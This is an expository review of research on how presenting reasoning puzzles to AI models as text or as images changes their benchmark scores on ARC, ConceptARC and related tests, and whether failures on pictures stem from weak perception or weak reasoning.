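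In those cases the marking missed right answers, as it might if a person wrote one in the wrong box, and the questions themselves had not become harder. But better marking doesn't remove every effect of layout. Hua and colleagues had human annotators check the answers to 300 questions, each answered under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. The average stayed steady because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Su and colleagues found that the better separators increased models' attention to the parts of the examples they needed, an effect unrelated to marking.

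Stronger models generally seem less sensitive to format. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of plain text, JSON and two other layouts, in which GPT-4 was still affected by layout, but less than GPT-3.5, and no layout was always best. Even an effect of a few points can matter, because on ConceptARC o3 outscored people by only 4.1 points, which is less than GPT-3.5's median spread.

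### Text against pictures outside ARC

A fair comparison of text and pictures needs items with the same content in both formats. *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this. Its 1,887 problems cover mathematical functions, graphs (networks of points joined by lines), science and chess, and each has a picture and one or more text versions. All the leading models did better with text. The gap was 28.7 points for Claude 3 Opus, 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.9 for Gemini Pro.

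Those gaps depend on which text version is compared with the picture, and switching between two text versions sometimes changed scores as much as switching between text and a picture. When asked whether two points in a graph were connected, GPT-4 Turbo scored 75.8% with a picture, 80.5% with a matrix of numbers and 95.1% with a story about whether someone could drive from one city to another. When asked to find the maximum flow through a network, Claude 3 Opus scored 12.5% with pictures, 56.3% with matrices and 73.4% with stories.

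In the chess task, models had to say who had won a game, and one of the text formats also contained extra information. GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.7% from PGN, a notation that lists every move, and 54.3% from a picture of the final board. Nobody can recover the moves from the final board, so these two formats don't contain the same information. FEN, which describes only the position, is a much closer match to the picture, and the model scored 50.4% with it, slightly worse than with the picture. IsoBench's overall scores for chess use PGN.

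*SEAM* chose its formats more carefully. Each of its 3,200 multiple-choice questions has a standard text notation and a standard picture, and the model can answer from either alone. Tang and colleagues tested 21 models. Overall, GPT-5 scored 80.4% from text and 63.2% from pictures, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 82.7% and 57.8%. The size of the gap varied greatly between subjects (guessing gives 25%):

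| Subject | Text format | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, picture | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | FEN | 71.0 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| Chemistry | SMILES | 91.0 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Music | ABC, which writes notes as letters | 80.6 | 34.3 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| Graphs | Matrix of 0s and 1s | 79.1 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 39.4 |

Tang and colleagues suggest that tokenisation explains part of this pattern. The matrices are easy to split correctly because they have a comma after every digit, and text has a large advantage there. Chess notation splits badly, and more than half of the models did at least as well from the picture of the board. But bad tokenisation is at most one cause among several, because SMILES strings for chemistry also split badly, and yet 19 of the 21 models did better from the strings than from the diagrams.

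The models also gave different answers in the two formats more often than their scores required. GPT-5 chose the same option from text and from the picture 62.7% of the time. If its successes in the two formats were unrelated and its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would agree with itself on

**0.804 × 0.632 + (0.196 × 0.368) / 3 ≈ 53%**

of the questions. Some questions are also easier than others in any format, which raises agreement by itself. So the model's answer to a question in one format says surprisingly little about whether it can answer the same question in the other.

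### Why a picture of text can be harder than text

The smallest change from text to image is to show the model a picture of the same words. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with several well-known tests. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems from text and 30.7% from images of the same text.

The model could read the words in the images. When Sun and colleagues had it copy them out first and then gave it the copy as ordinary text, it solved 94.8% of the problems. But it answered differently depending on the format. From text, it wrote 617 characters on average and worked through the problem, while from images it wrote 32 and mostly went straight to an answer. The researchers then trained the model on its own written solutions, paired with the images, and its score from images rose to 92.7%. The model already had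 the mathematical ability, but image input had not led it to write out the working it needed to use that ability.

Small changes in format can have large effects on scores. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored about 95% when the whole prompt was text and when the whole prompt was an image, but 4.5% when the question was an image and the instruction was text. Changing the font could move scores by up to 38 points, and imitation handwriting lowered them the most. In *SEAM*, by contrast, rotating the pictures, removing their colour or changing their resolution moved scores by about three points at most. Models may be more robust to changes in a diagram than to changes in the look of written words.

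Models can also misread pictures of grids, especially when the cells contain filled squares rather than symbols. Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, asked three leading models to copy out fifteen 15×15 grids, each drawn once with typed symbols in the cells and once with filled squares. Both versions were images, so tokenisation of the input text could not explain a difference. The score was F1, which penalises both missed and invented cells. Claude Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 scored about 84% with symbols and Gemini 3 scored 63%, but with squares all three fell to between 29% and 39%. The squares had no lines between them, which must have made counting harder. Still, a coloured ARC grid looks much more like the squares than like the symbols, and people generally find coloured areas easier to take in than symbols.

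### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

The gap between models' scores on text and on images of text has almost disappeared on some material. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. It scored 1.4 points lower with images of text than with text on MMLU, 1.1 points lower on graduate-level science and 0.7 points higher on the school mathematics.

Newer models also show small gaps in chemistry. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) paired every figure in a set of competition-level problems with a written description and tested seven models in both formats. On whole problems, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 6.5 to 7.7 points higher with the descriptions. The other three scored slightly higher with the figures, by at most 2.0 points (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Across all seven, the average advantage of text was about 3.5 points. But when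 Claude Opus 5 received the correct result of the previous step before each question, it scored 3.2 points higher with the figures.

These descriptions probably exaggerate the advantage of text, because the people who wrote them had already done part of the work by extracting what a competent reader would see in each figure. The advantage also depends on how well the describer reads the figure. When Guo and colleagues instead let the models ask another AI model what the figures showed, Claude Opus 5's score on whole problems dropped from 61.5% to 46.2%.

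Other work from 2026 still finds large gaps. *TwinICL* (2026) tests whether models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is closer to what ARC requires. All six models did better with text, by 12 to 29 points (20 on average) when given sixteen examples. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces individual words in a question with pictures of the things they name. One picture lowered scores by 13.5 points on average, and several pictures lowered them by around 20, although models trained to reason at length lost less. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), every model tested did worse on competition mathematics when the problems were given as images, even though the models could recover the text.

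These benchmarks use different questions and models, so comparing their results by date doesn't show a clear trend. Together, the results suggest that strong models can now handle images of printed text and many scientific figures nearly as well as ordinary text, but still do worse when they have to learn a rule from pictures. Text is still the safer format for most models on most tasks, but there are now enough exceptions that an evaluator can't assume this for a particular model.

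### Using pictures to find the rule and text to apply it

If text and pictures have different weaknesses, a model might do better with both. The ARC study by Zhang and colleagues splits each puzzle into two steps. The model first looks at the example pairs as coloured pictures and writes down the rule in words. The same model then gets the rule, the examples and the test grid as text, and writes out the answer. To find out which format suited which step, the researchers changed them one at a time on the 400 evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. These are the percentages solved:

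| Model | Text, in a single step | Rule from text, applied in text | Rule from pictures, applied in text | Rule from pictures, applied in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.25 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.25 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Pictures improved the models' results by 3.0 to 3.5 points when they had to find rules, but hurt them badly when they had to apply the rules. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to imprecision. When a large grid is shown as a picture, a model may confuse a cell with its neighbour, and in ARC one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

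The gains are small. Three percentage points is twelve tasks out of 400, and the models' outputs are somewhat random, so a single gain of this size could be luck. Luck is less likely here because all three models gained by a similar amount. For GPT-4o, nearly half of the total improvement came from writing down a rule at all.

A second method uses pictures to check answers. A program draws the model's text answer as a picture, and the model judges whether it fits the examples. If not, the model tries again, up to three times. GPT-4o rose from 8.25% to 12.0% this way, but only to 8.75% when it checked its answers as text. Both versions allowed the same number of attempts, so the improvement can't come only from trying again. With both methods together, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 42.25% and o4-mini 46.75%.

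Splitting a task between pictures and text doesn't make up for a model's poor reading of pictures. Unsal and Akkus (2025) report in *EasyARC* that vision-language models scored near 0% on ARC when given only images. They then built much simpler puzzles, showing the examples as a picture and giving the test grid as text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model they tested that scored above 20% on these. QVQ-72B first transcribed the pictures into text and reasoned from that, so its score from images partly measured how well it transcribed them.

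Giving a model both formats at once, without assigning them to different steps, works less reliably. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues on a single ARC task, answers had a median of 69% of cells correct when the prompt combined labelled rows, labelled columns, JSON and an image, against about 42% with the image alone, though getting most cells right doesn't solve the puzzle. On IsoBench, Fu and colleagues gained up to 9.4 points on graph problems over the best single format. But *Compose and Fuse* (2025) later found on the same benchmark that adding a picture to good text helped little or not at all, and sometimes hurt slightly.

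*SEAM* contains one large exception. GPT-5 correctly answered 79.1% of the graph questions from matrices, 68.4% from pictures, and 99.9% from both. There were four kinds of graph question, and a model would score roughly 79% by solving three kinds perfectly and guessing on the fourth. The whole gain from adding pictures may therefore come from one kind of question that was hard to answer from the matrix. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 97.4% with the matrix to 93.6% with both.

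The ARC results show that M(image) − M(text), a term in the second way of splitting the gap between people and models, is a net figure. A model may find the rule more easily from the picture and still score lower, because it loses more when applying the rule than it gained by finding it. A low score from pictures therefore doesn't show that the model failed to see the pattern. The score from text also isn't the best the same model can do, since it can solve a few more puzzles when it sees the examples as pictures first.

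## What happened when models got the same puzzles as text and as images?

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) was the first study to compare the two formats on ConceptARC. It responded to the complaint that it is unfair to show people pictures while models read text, by also testing the newly released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could accept images. The study used 48 very simple tasks, which ConceptARC's creators had made to check that participants were paying attention. People solved 95% of these from images. GPT-4 solved 69% from text, but GPT-4V solved at most 25% from images, so the gap between people and the model was much larger when both were given images.

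GPT-4 scored below people in both formats, and the format affected only the size of the gap. By 2025, models had improved so much on text that the format could also determine whether people or models scored higher.

### All 480 tasks in both formats

Beger and colleagues released the first version of their ConceptARC study in October 2025 and have since revised it. They gave all 480 tasks to o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both as text and as images. In the image version, one picture showed the example pairs and a second showed the test grid. The researchers tested the models on each version with and without the ability to write and run Python code.

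The models had to write out their rule as well as the answer. When they worked from images, they also had to translate colours into digits, a step the text version didn't require.

The human scores came from the 2023 study that introduced ConceptARC. Its participants, recruited online, saw only images. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each solver got right on the first attempt, with the models at medium reasoning effort:

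| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

Without Python, o3 is 4.1 points ahead of people if it reads text and 67.4 points behind if it sees images. The model and the puzzles are the same in both comparisons. Splitting the gap through the model's score on images, as in the second equation in the first section, gives

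**73.0 − 77.1 = (73.0 − 5.6) + (5.6 − 77.1) = 67.4 − 71.5 = −4.1**

The format effect on o3 is larger than the gap between o3 and people in either format.

o3's lead over people on text is also much less certain than its deficit on images. With 480 answers, chance could move o3's score by almost four points in either direction, and the tasks come in groups of three that share a rule, which adds to the uncertainty. At low reasoning effort, o3 scored 68.3% on text and trailed people. On images, it scored 6.7% at low effort, and more effort didn't help.

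Marking affected one of the scores a lot. The researchers followed the ARC Prize practice of rejecting any grid in the wrong layout. When they also accepted correct grids with, say, extra brackets or commas, Claude's score on text rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost level with people. The scores of o3 and Gemini on text stayed the same, and so did all three models' scores on images. (They still rejected a few image answers that described the grid in words, although the prompt rather seemed to invite this.)

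The layout of the images might matter more. In preliminary trials, Mitchell and colleagues found that GPT-4V solved no puzzles when one picture contained several grids, so they gave each grid its own picture. Beger and colleagues put all the examples in one picture and didn't report trying other layouts. A better layout might have raised the 5.6%, but it would have had to add 71.5 points to close the gap.

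Python helped o3 with images because o3 could use computer vision software to extract the grid from the picture. Its 29.2% score therefore partly reflects how well it turned images into text. It still scored 43.8 points below people.

### Some answers are harder to write than others

The average scores don't show the large differences between concepts. With text and Python, o3 scored 80% on the "Count" tasks, compared with 61% for people. On "Clean Up", where the solver has to remove stray cells from a pattern, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%.

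Beger and colleagues point out that the answer to a counting task is often just a short row or column, while a cleaning task requires the solver to reproduce most of the original grid. A model has to write out every digit correctly. People had an editor with a copy button, which presumably let them start from the test grid and change a few cells. Some of the difference between people and models on these tasks may therefore come from how they had to enter the answer rather than how the puzzle was presented.

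### Right answers from unintended rules

Because the researchers asked for a written rule, they could check more than the final grid. They sorted the rules by hand into three classes. A rule was correct-intended if it expressed the idea the puzzle's designers intended, correct-unintended if it fitted all the examples but expressed a different idea, and incorrect if it did not fit the examples.

On one task, the models gave all three kinds of rule. The task's examples show several objects, and the top and bottom ones disappear. Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, which is correct-intended. Gemini's was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule is correct-unintended because it fits every example, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The rule from o3 was to remove every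 object of the smallest size, which is incorrect because it doesn't fit all the examples.

The researchers used the runs with Python for the main comparison. On text, about 27% of correct answers from both o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 19% of Claude's. For people, the figure was about 7%.

Models also sometimes wrote the intended rule but got the grid wrong. The next table compares the percentage of tasks a model solved with the percentage for which it wrote the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. Beger and colleagues report the totals for images, and the totals for text are calculated from their breakdown of the rules.

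| Model, with Python | Text: solved | Text: intended rule | Images: solved | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

If competence means finding the rule the designers intended, accuracy overstated o3's competence by about 18 points on text and understated it by about 11 points on images. The gap on images was larger without Python, when o3 wrote the intended rule for roughly 30% of the tasks but solved only 5.6%. The researchers attribute many of these failures to o3 misreading the grids.

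Claude is an exception on text. It solved some tasks with unintended rules, but on slightly more tasks it found the intended rule and was still marked wrong, so its accuracy roughly matched how often it found the intended rule. o3 was 20 points more accurate than Claude on text, even though the two found the intended rule equally often.

Format also affected the models' rules much less than their answers. When o3 with Python got the puzzles as images instead of text, its accuracy fell by 46 points, but the share of its rules that were the intended ones fell by only 17 points. In the ARC experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models did slightly better when they derived rules from pictures, but they saw the examples again as text before they answered, which gave them a chance to correct a slightly wrong rule.

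### Is an unintended rule a worse rule?

A few examples rarely determine a single rule. Another ConceptARC task shows a line of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Here is a simplified version with digits:

```
2 2 7 2 2        →  7
4 4 4 1 4 4 4    →  1
```

The rules "take the middle colour" and "take the rarest colour" both fit. If the test is 9 9 5 9 9, both give 5, so the score doesn't show which was used. If the test is 5 8 8 8 8, the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 5. On the real task, Claude found the colours that appeared least often and chose the second smallest by number, which was the correct answer.

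Stephen Downes, a researcher in online learning, commented on the study that part of the difficulty of these puzzles is working out what their author intended. That is a fair objection to treating every unintended rule as a failure of reasoning. Some unintended rules are also quite close to the intended idea. In a task about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule deleted magenta cells that touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. A programmer might well define "outside" that way, although the rule would not delete the middle of a thick magenta object.

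However, the study's own figures suggest that the distinction between intended and unintended rules matters. On text puzzles, o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it wrote an intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it wrote an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. The corresponding figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Unintended rules may be more common on difficult tasks, which would explain some of the difference, but many of them failed on the next grid.

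I accept that text accuracy overstated o3's grasp of the intended concepts, but o3 may still have been reasoning. A model that searches for any rule consistent with the examples is doing a kind of induction, and its mistakes come from choosing rules that people would find unnatural.

### How good is the comparison with people?

The human figure of 7% is the least certain part of the analysis. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or unclear, so the researchers couldn't classify it. If all of these rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's and higher than Claude's. If they resembled the rules that could be classified, it would be 9%. The second assumption seems much more plausible, since a vague description is little evidence that the rule was unintended or incorrect, but the data don't rule out the first.

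Under the second assumption, people gave both the right answer and the intended rule on about two thirds of tasks, compared with 55% for o3 on text. People are then clearly ahead, although o3 was slightly ahead on accuracy alone.

The 2023 study didn't collect participants' rules for wrong answers. Some participants must have understood a puzzle but clicked on the wrong cell, just as the models sometimes found the rule but wrote the wrong digits, and there is no way to count them. The first-attempt score of 73% may therefore understate people's competence too. Mitchell and colleagues report that people scored 91% on the same 480 tasks when they had three guesses.

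Format confounds the comparison of rules as well as scores. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because 30% of o3's correct answers on images also came with unintended or incorrect rules. But o3 could use Python in those runs and may have been working from digits it had extracted from the picture.

Beger and colleagues found that the written rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases they examined, including cases where the grid was wrong. The rules were therefore probably related to the answers, but they may not show how the models solved the puzzles, since a model could find an answer in one way and describe it in another.

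The classification looks reasonably reliable. Four annotators independently sorted 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on about 85%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70. The annotators accepted a rule from o3 that described the middle colour as a list element with a particular index, so they weren't simply marking down technical language.

The models were less consistent than the annotators. Each model attempted 48 test grids three times from text, and its three rules for a grid fell into the same class only about 55% of the time. The overall percentages hardly changed between runs, so they are a fair measure of how often a model uses unintended rules. But a single rule is weak evidence of what the model would do on another attempt at the same puzzle.

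### Do newer models still show the gap?

All three models date from the first half of 2025, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. Nobody seems to have published results for current models on the image version, so the 5.6% should not be quoted as a fact about AI in late 2026.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reran the text version with eight models that anyone can download. Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.7%, Gemma 4 31B 79.0% and GPT-OSS-120B 74.9%, all above the 73% that people scored from images. The marking was more lenient about the layout of answers than in the 2025 study.

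The same three models scored 63.5%, 58.0% and 45.4% on 1,600 new tasks built around the same concepts, although the researchers judged the new tasks no harder. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, and the models may have trained on them. Beger and colleagues found a related weakness in GPT-5.2, which did worse on ARC when other symbols replaced the usual digits. No people attempted the 1,600 new tasks, so it is unclear whether the three models are above or below human level on them.

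Each new task has ten test grids, so researchers can check whether a model's rules are reliable without reading the rules. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. This suggests that a single correct grid, which is all that ConceptARC accuracy counts, is weak evidence that a model has found a rule it can apply generally.

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives only indirect evidence about images, because it didn't test models on pictures alone. Its 200 ARC-style puzzles have rules that imitate real things, such as ice melting in hot water. GPT-5.2 solved 38.3% of them from digits alone and 37.3% when it also had pictures, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 23.9% to 18.7%. The prompts with pictures also encouraged the models to look for analogies, so the pictures may not be responsible for the drop. Undergraduates, who saw the puzzles as images, gave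 correct answers 58.4% of the time with one attempt each. That was well above the models' scores, even though the models had the puzzles as text and got credit if any of six attempts was right.

Ferrara (2026), in *DominoBench*, compared pictures alone with text alone, using current models on a different kind of problem. The models had to predict who would be hit when a ball set off a chain of ramps, seesaws and dominoes. Replacing the picture with a list of exact positions raised the Claude 5.5 models' scores by at most 6 points, compared with the 55-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4's two scores on ConceptARC. The smaller difference could mean that newer models read pictures much better, but it could also be due to the difficulty of the DominoBench problems. In either format, the models usually failed to work out the calculation that decided the outcome, and exact positions are little use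 to a model that doesn't know what to calculate. The gap could still be large on ConceptARC, where even the 2025 models solved most of the puzzles when given the digits.

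## Do low scores on picture puzzles reflect weak perception or weak reasoning?

On ConceptARC, o3 solved most of the puzzles from text but very few from images, so an inability to find rules can't have been the main reason it failed on the images. Some researchers think that models score below people on picture puzzles in general because they misread the pictures, and that the models reason better than their scores suggest.

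Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this account directly in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. They define perception as recognising the objects in an image, and reasoning as finding the pattern that connects those objects across the examples and applying it to a new case.

### Describing each picture before solving the puzzle

One of their examples comes from Mini-ARC, a set of ARC-like puzzles with smaller grids and simpler rules. Here 1 is blue, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

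```
0 0 0 0 0        3 0 0 0 0
3 3 0 0 0        0 3 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 0   →    0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1        0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 4 1        0 0 0 0 0
```

The green shape has turned 180 degrees, and the small square in the bottom right has disappeared. The yellow cell's position in that square determines how far the green shape turns.

A model normally gets all the examples at once. Wang and colleagues split the work into two stages. First, a model describes each image separately in words. It never sees an input beside its output, so it can't describe what changed between them. Then a model receives the whole puzzle with the descriptions added, and must infer the rule and answer. When the same model does both stages and its score rises, Wang and colleagues attribute the whole gain to better perception, because the descriptions shouldn't make the rule easier to find.

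They also used two other sets of puzzles. In Bongard-LOGO, a model sees some drawings that share a concept and some that lack it, and must classify new ones. In ACRE, it sees which collections of objects make a board light up, and must say whether a new collection would light it, would not, or can't be determined. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including results that Wang and colleagues added for the version published in July 2026:

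| Puzzles | Solver | Solver alone | With its own descriptions | With a stronger model's descriptions | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 | 32.89 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 34.22 |
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 | 31.54 (o1) | 52.03 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62 | 73 | 80 (o1) | 78 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22 | 34.5 | 82.5 (GPT-4o) | 93 |

On ACRE, LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023, did nearly as well as GPT-4o when given GPT-4o's descriptions of the pictures. Most of the difference between the two models on these puzzles therefore came from how well they extracted information from the images.

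The results on Mini-ARC are less clear. Even with its own descriptions, GPT-4o failed about 80% of the puzzles. With o1's descriptions, GPT-4o closed only about half of the gap between its score and o1's. Wang and colleagues suspect that o1 had trained on Mini-ARC, because it beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Mini-ARC but does worse than Claude on ARC. o1 may also reason better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not train to work through problems at length.

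### What went wrong in the failures

The researchers also read GPT-4o's written reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong:

| Outcome | GPT-4o alone | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Misperceived the examples | 38 | 22 |
| Misperceived the test grid | 1 | 2 |
| Inferred the wrong rule | 4 | 9 |
| Misapplied the right rule | 1 | 4 |
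| Solved the puzzle | 6 | 13 |

Misperceiving the examples was the earliest error in 38 of the 44 failures without descriptions. This count may overstate the role of perception because it leaves out any later errors. If a model misreads a grid but would have missed the rule anyway, the failure still counts as one of perception.

As the second column shows, GPT-4o made 15 fewer perception errors with descriptions but solved only seven more puzzles, because reasoning errors rose by eight. Among the puzzles it perceived correctly, it solved 6 of 11 without descriptions and 13 of 26 with them. If it solved the rest at about the same rate, perfect perception would bring its score to about 50% on puzzles that Wang and colleagues chose for their simplicity. Perception was the bigger obstacle, but GPT-4o's reasoning was also weak.

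The same calculation supports the perception account more strongly on Bongard-LOGO. GPT-4o alone solved 62 of the 68 puzzles in which the researchers found no perception error, though guessing would get half of them right.

The classification also depends on telling the two kinds of error apart in a model's writing, which is hard. In Wang and colleagues' example of a perception error, the model writes that the cells marked 3 stayed in place and everything else turned to 0, but the 3s had moved. The model may have misread the output grid, or it may have assumed the rule "erase everything except the 3s" and then described the grid to fit.

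The sample also refers to numbers, and the prompt for describing a Mini-ARC grid explains that 0 is the background and that different values are different colours. GPT-4o may therefore have been reading digits instead of looking at a coloured picture. In that case, the jump from 8% to 20% shows that turning digits into a list of objects helps, and has little to do with visual perception.

### Did the descriptions only improve perception?

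Describing the images separately prevents clues from passing between them, but the Mini-ARC prompt specifies what to describe: the shapes and locations of objects, any further patterns, and the dominant colours. Wang and colleagues chose these features because people notice them. Dividing a grid into objects is the first of the basic abilities that Chollet built ARC around, so prompting for objects may do part of the abstraction.

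Writing a description may also help simply because it makes the model write more before it answers. Sun and colleagues traced failures on images of printed text to models skipping their working. Wang and colleagues tested whether the gain came from having two formats at once. GPT-4o scored 70% on Bongard-LOGO from descriptions alone and 73% from descriptions and images together, so most of the benefit came from the text. Wang and colleagues did not test whether writing the same amount about something else would have helped.

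In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) propose a third explanation, that models perceive what they need but fail to use it. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on simple questions about the position and category of everyday objects. In one kind of task, the model had to pick out an object by its category and ignore the others. It scored 56% from images and 78% when its own captions replaced the images. It also scored 78% with captions guaranteed to be correct, so its own captions were evidently good enough. But when it received the images together with its own captions, it scored 54%, so having the right information in the input was not sufficient.

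On questions about location, the model's score rose from 44% to 73% with its own captions and to 99% with correct ones. This suggests that it misperceived some locations and failed to use others that it had perceived.

These are mostly older models. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, ran a similar test on two much newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 209 puzzles made from pictures of everyday objects, and each model had to describe a puzzle and then solve it in the same response. Another model judged the descriptions against reference versions, which human annotators had checked to make sure they didn't hint at the rule. The last column below follows from the published percentages:

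| Model | Correct descriptions (%) | Right answers after a correct description (%) | Right answers after a faulty description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2 | 69.2 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 90.7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7 | 88.1 | 88 |

The two newer models still got about 9% and 12% of the puzzles wrong after describing them correctly. Poor perception is unlikely to explain those failures, unless the judge missed errors in the descriptions.

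More surprisingly, the last column shows that GPT-4o rarely solved a puzzle it had described badly, while a faulty description made almost no difference for the newer models. Each newer model had only about 30 such puzzles, but the contrast with GPT-4o is very large. Either the faults were trivial, or the models used visual information they hadn't written down. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a model may do the latter. A current model's description of a picture may therefore be a poor guide to what it perceived.

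The method also doesn't work for some of the puzzles where perception probably matters most. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues left out rotated figures and three-dimensional shapes because a description would either lose too much detail or give the answer away. On their full set of abstract puzzles, which includes both, three leading models averaged between 41% and 71%, while people scored 90%.

The reverse experiment is to give a model the rule and test whether it can apply it to the pictures. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, using the original Bongard problems from 1970, each of which shows six drawings that fit a concept and six that don't. The models were given the correct rule and ten labelled drawings, and had to classify the remaining two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 77.5%, where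 guessing would give 50%. These errors can't come from failing to find the rule. The gap between the models was much wider when they had to find the rule themselves. Claude solved 44 of 99 problems and GPT-4o solved 24, while the average person solved 47.

### Larger grids are harder for models but not for people

A different argument for the perception account comes from models that read ARC as text. The researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar (anokas) made it in a blog post, *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, within days of OpenAI announcing o3's score in December 2024. The post sorts 400 public ARC tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks and struggled above about 512 cells. o3, which solved 366 of the tasks, struggled only above perhaps 4,096 cells.

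Larger grids could have harder rules. To check, Bober-Irizar used data from an earlier study in which about ten online workers had tried each task. Grid size made no visible difference to how well they did. The o3 model beat the average worker on small tasks but did worse on the largest ones.

Bober-Irizar then enlarged some tasks by duplicating every row and column, so that each cell became a 2×2 block. The smaller model o1-mini solved only 8 of 39 enlarged tasks, although it had solved all 39 at their normal size. Some of this drop is due to chance, because models don't solve the same tasks every time. When Bober-Irizar retested 57 tasks that ARC Prize had recorded as solved, without changing them, o1-mini failed about a third and solved the other 39. It failed about four fifths of those 39 when they were enlarged.

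This is good evidence that ARC scores partly measure how large a grid a model can handle. Most tasks have around 1,024 cells, so a model whose limit rises from 512 cells to 4,096 will gain many points at once, even if it is no better at finding rules. Bober-Irizar concludes that ARC may have understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated the improvement in o3.

The result from enlarging the puzzles is weaker evidence that the difficulty lies in perception. An enlarged answer has four times as many digits, and a single slip makes it wrong. Bober-Irizar himself noticed cases where o3 clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or wrote a grid of the wrong size. Enlarging can also change the rule slightly, since "move one cell to the right" becomes "move two". Because the models were reading digits, the result also can't explain why models do badly with images.

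Banwait (2026) makes the same argument about ARC-AGI-3 in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, but bases the comparison of digits with pictures on a single trial of one game level.

### A vision model that learned only from ARC

If the main obstacle is that language models read grids as a line of digits, a model designed for images should do well without any knowledge of language. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*. It has 18 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. They trained it on the 400 ARC training tasks and about 1,000 extra computer-generated examples of each. For each new task, they briefly trained it further on that task's own examples and on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of them.

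The vision model solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set with two guesses per task. Combining it with a second vision model raised the score to 60.4%, about the same as the 60.2% that Hu and colleagues cite for the average person. They list scores of 44.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Grok 4.

Features borrowed from computer vision raised the score considerably. A basic version of the model scored 26.8%. Giving it each cell's row and column, instead of the cell's place in a single sequence, raised this to 43.0%. Most of the remaining gain came from placing the grids at random positions and sizes on a larger canvas during training, so that the model learned to ignore position and size. Varying the size alone added 6.2 points, which fits with o1-mini's trouble with enlarged grids.

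The result shows that a solver can get an average human score on ARC-AGI-1 without using language or writing out any reasoning. Treating the grid as two-dimensional clearly helps. But despite its title, the study provides little evidence about whether models can see, because the model never receives a picture in the ordinary sense. It receives the colour number of each cell, already in its correct position on the grid, so it can't confuse two shades or lose track of where a cell ends.

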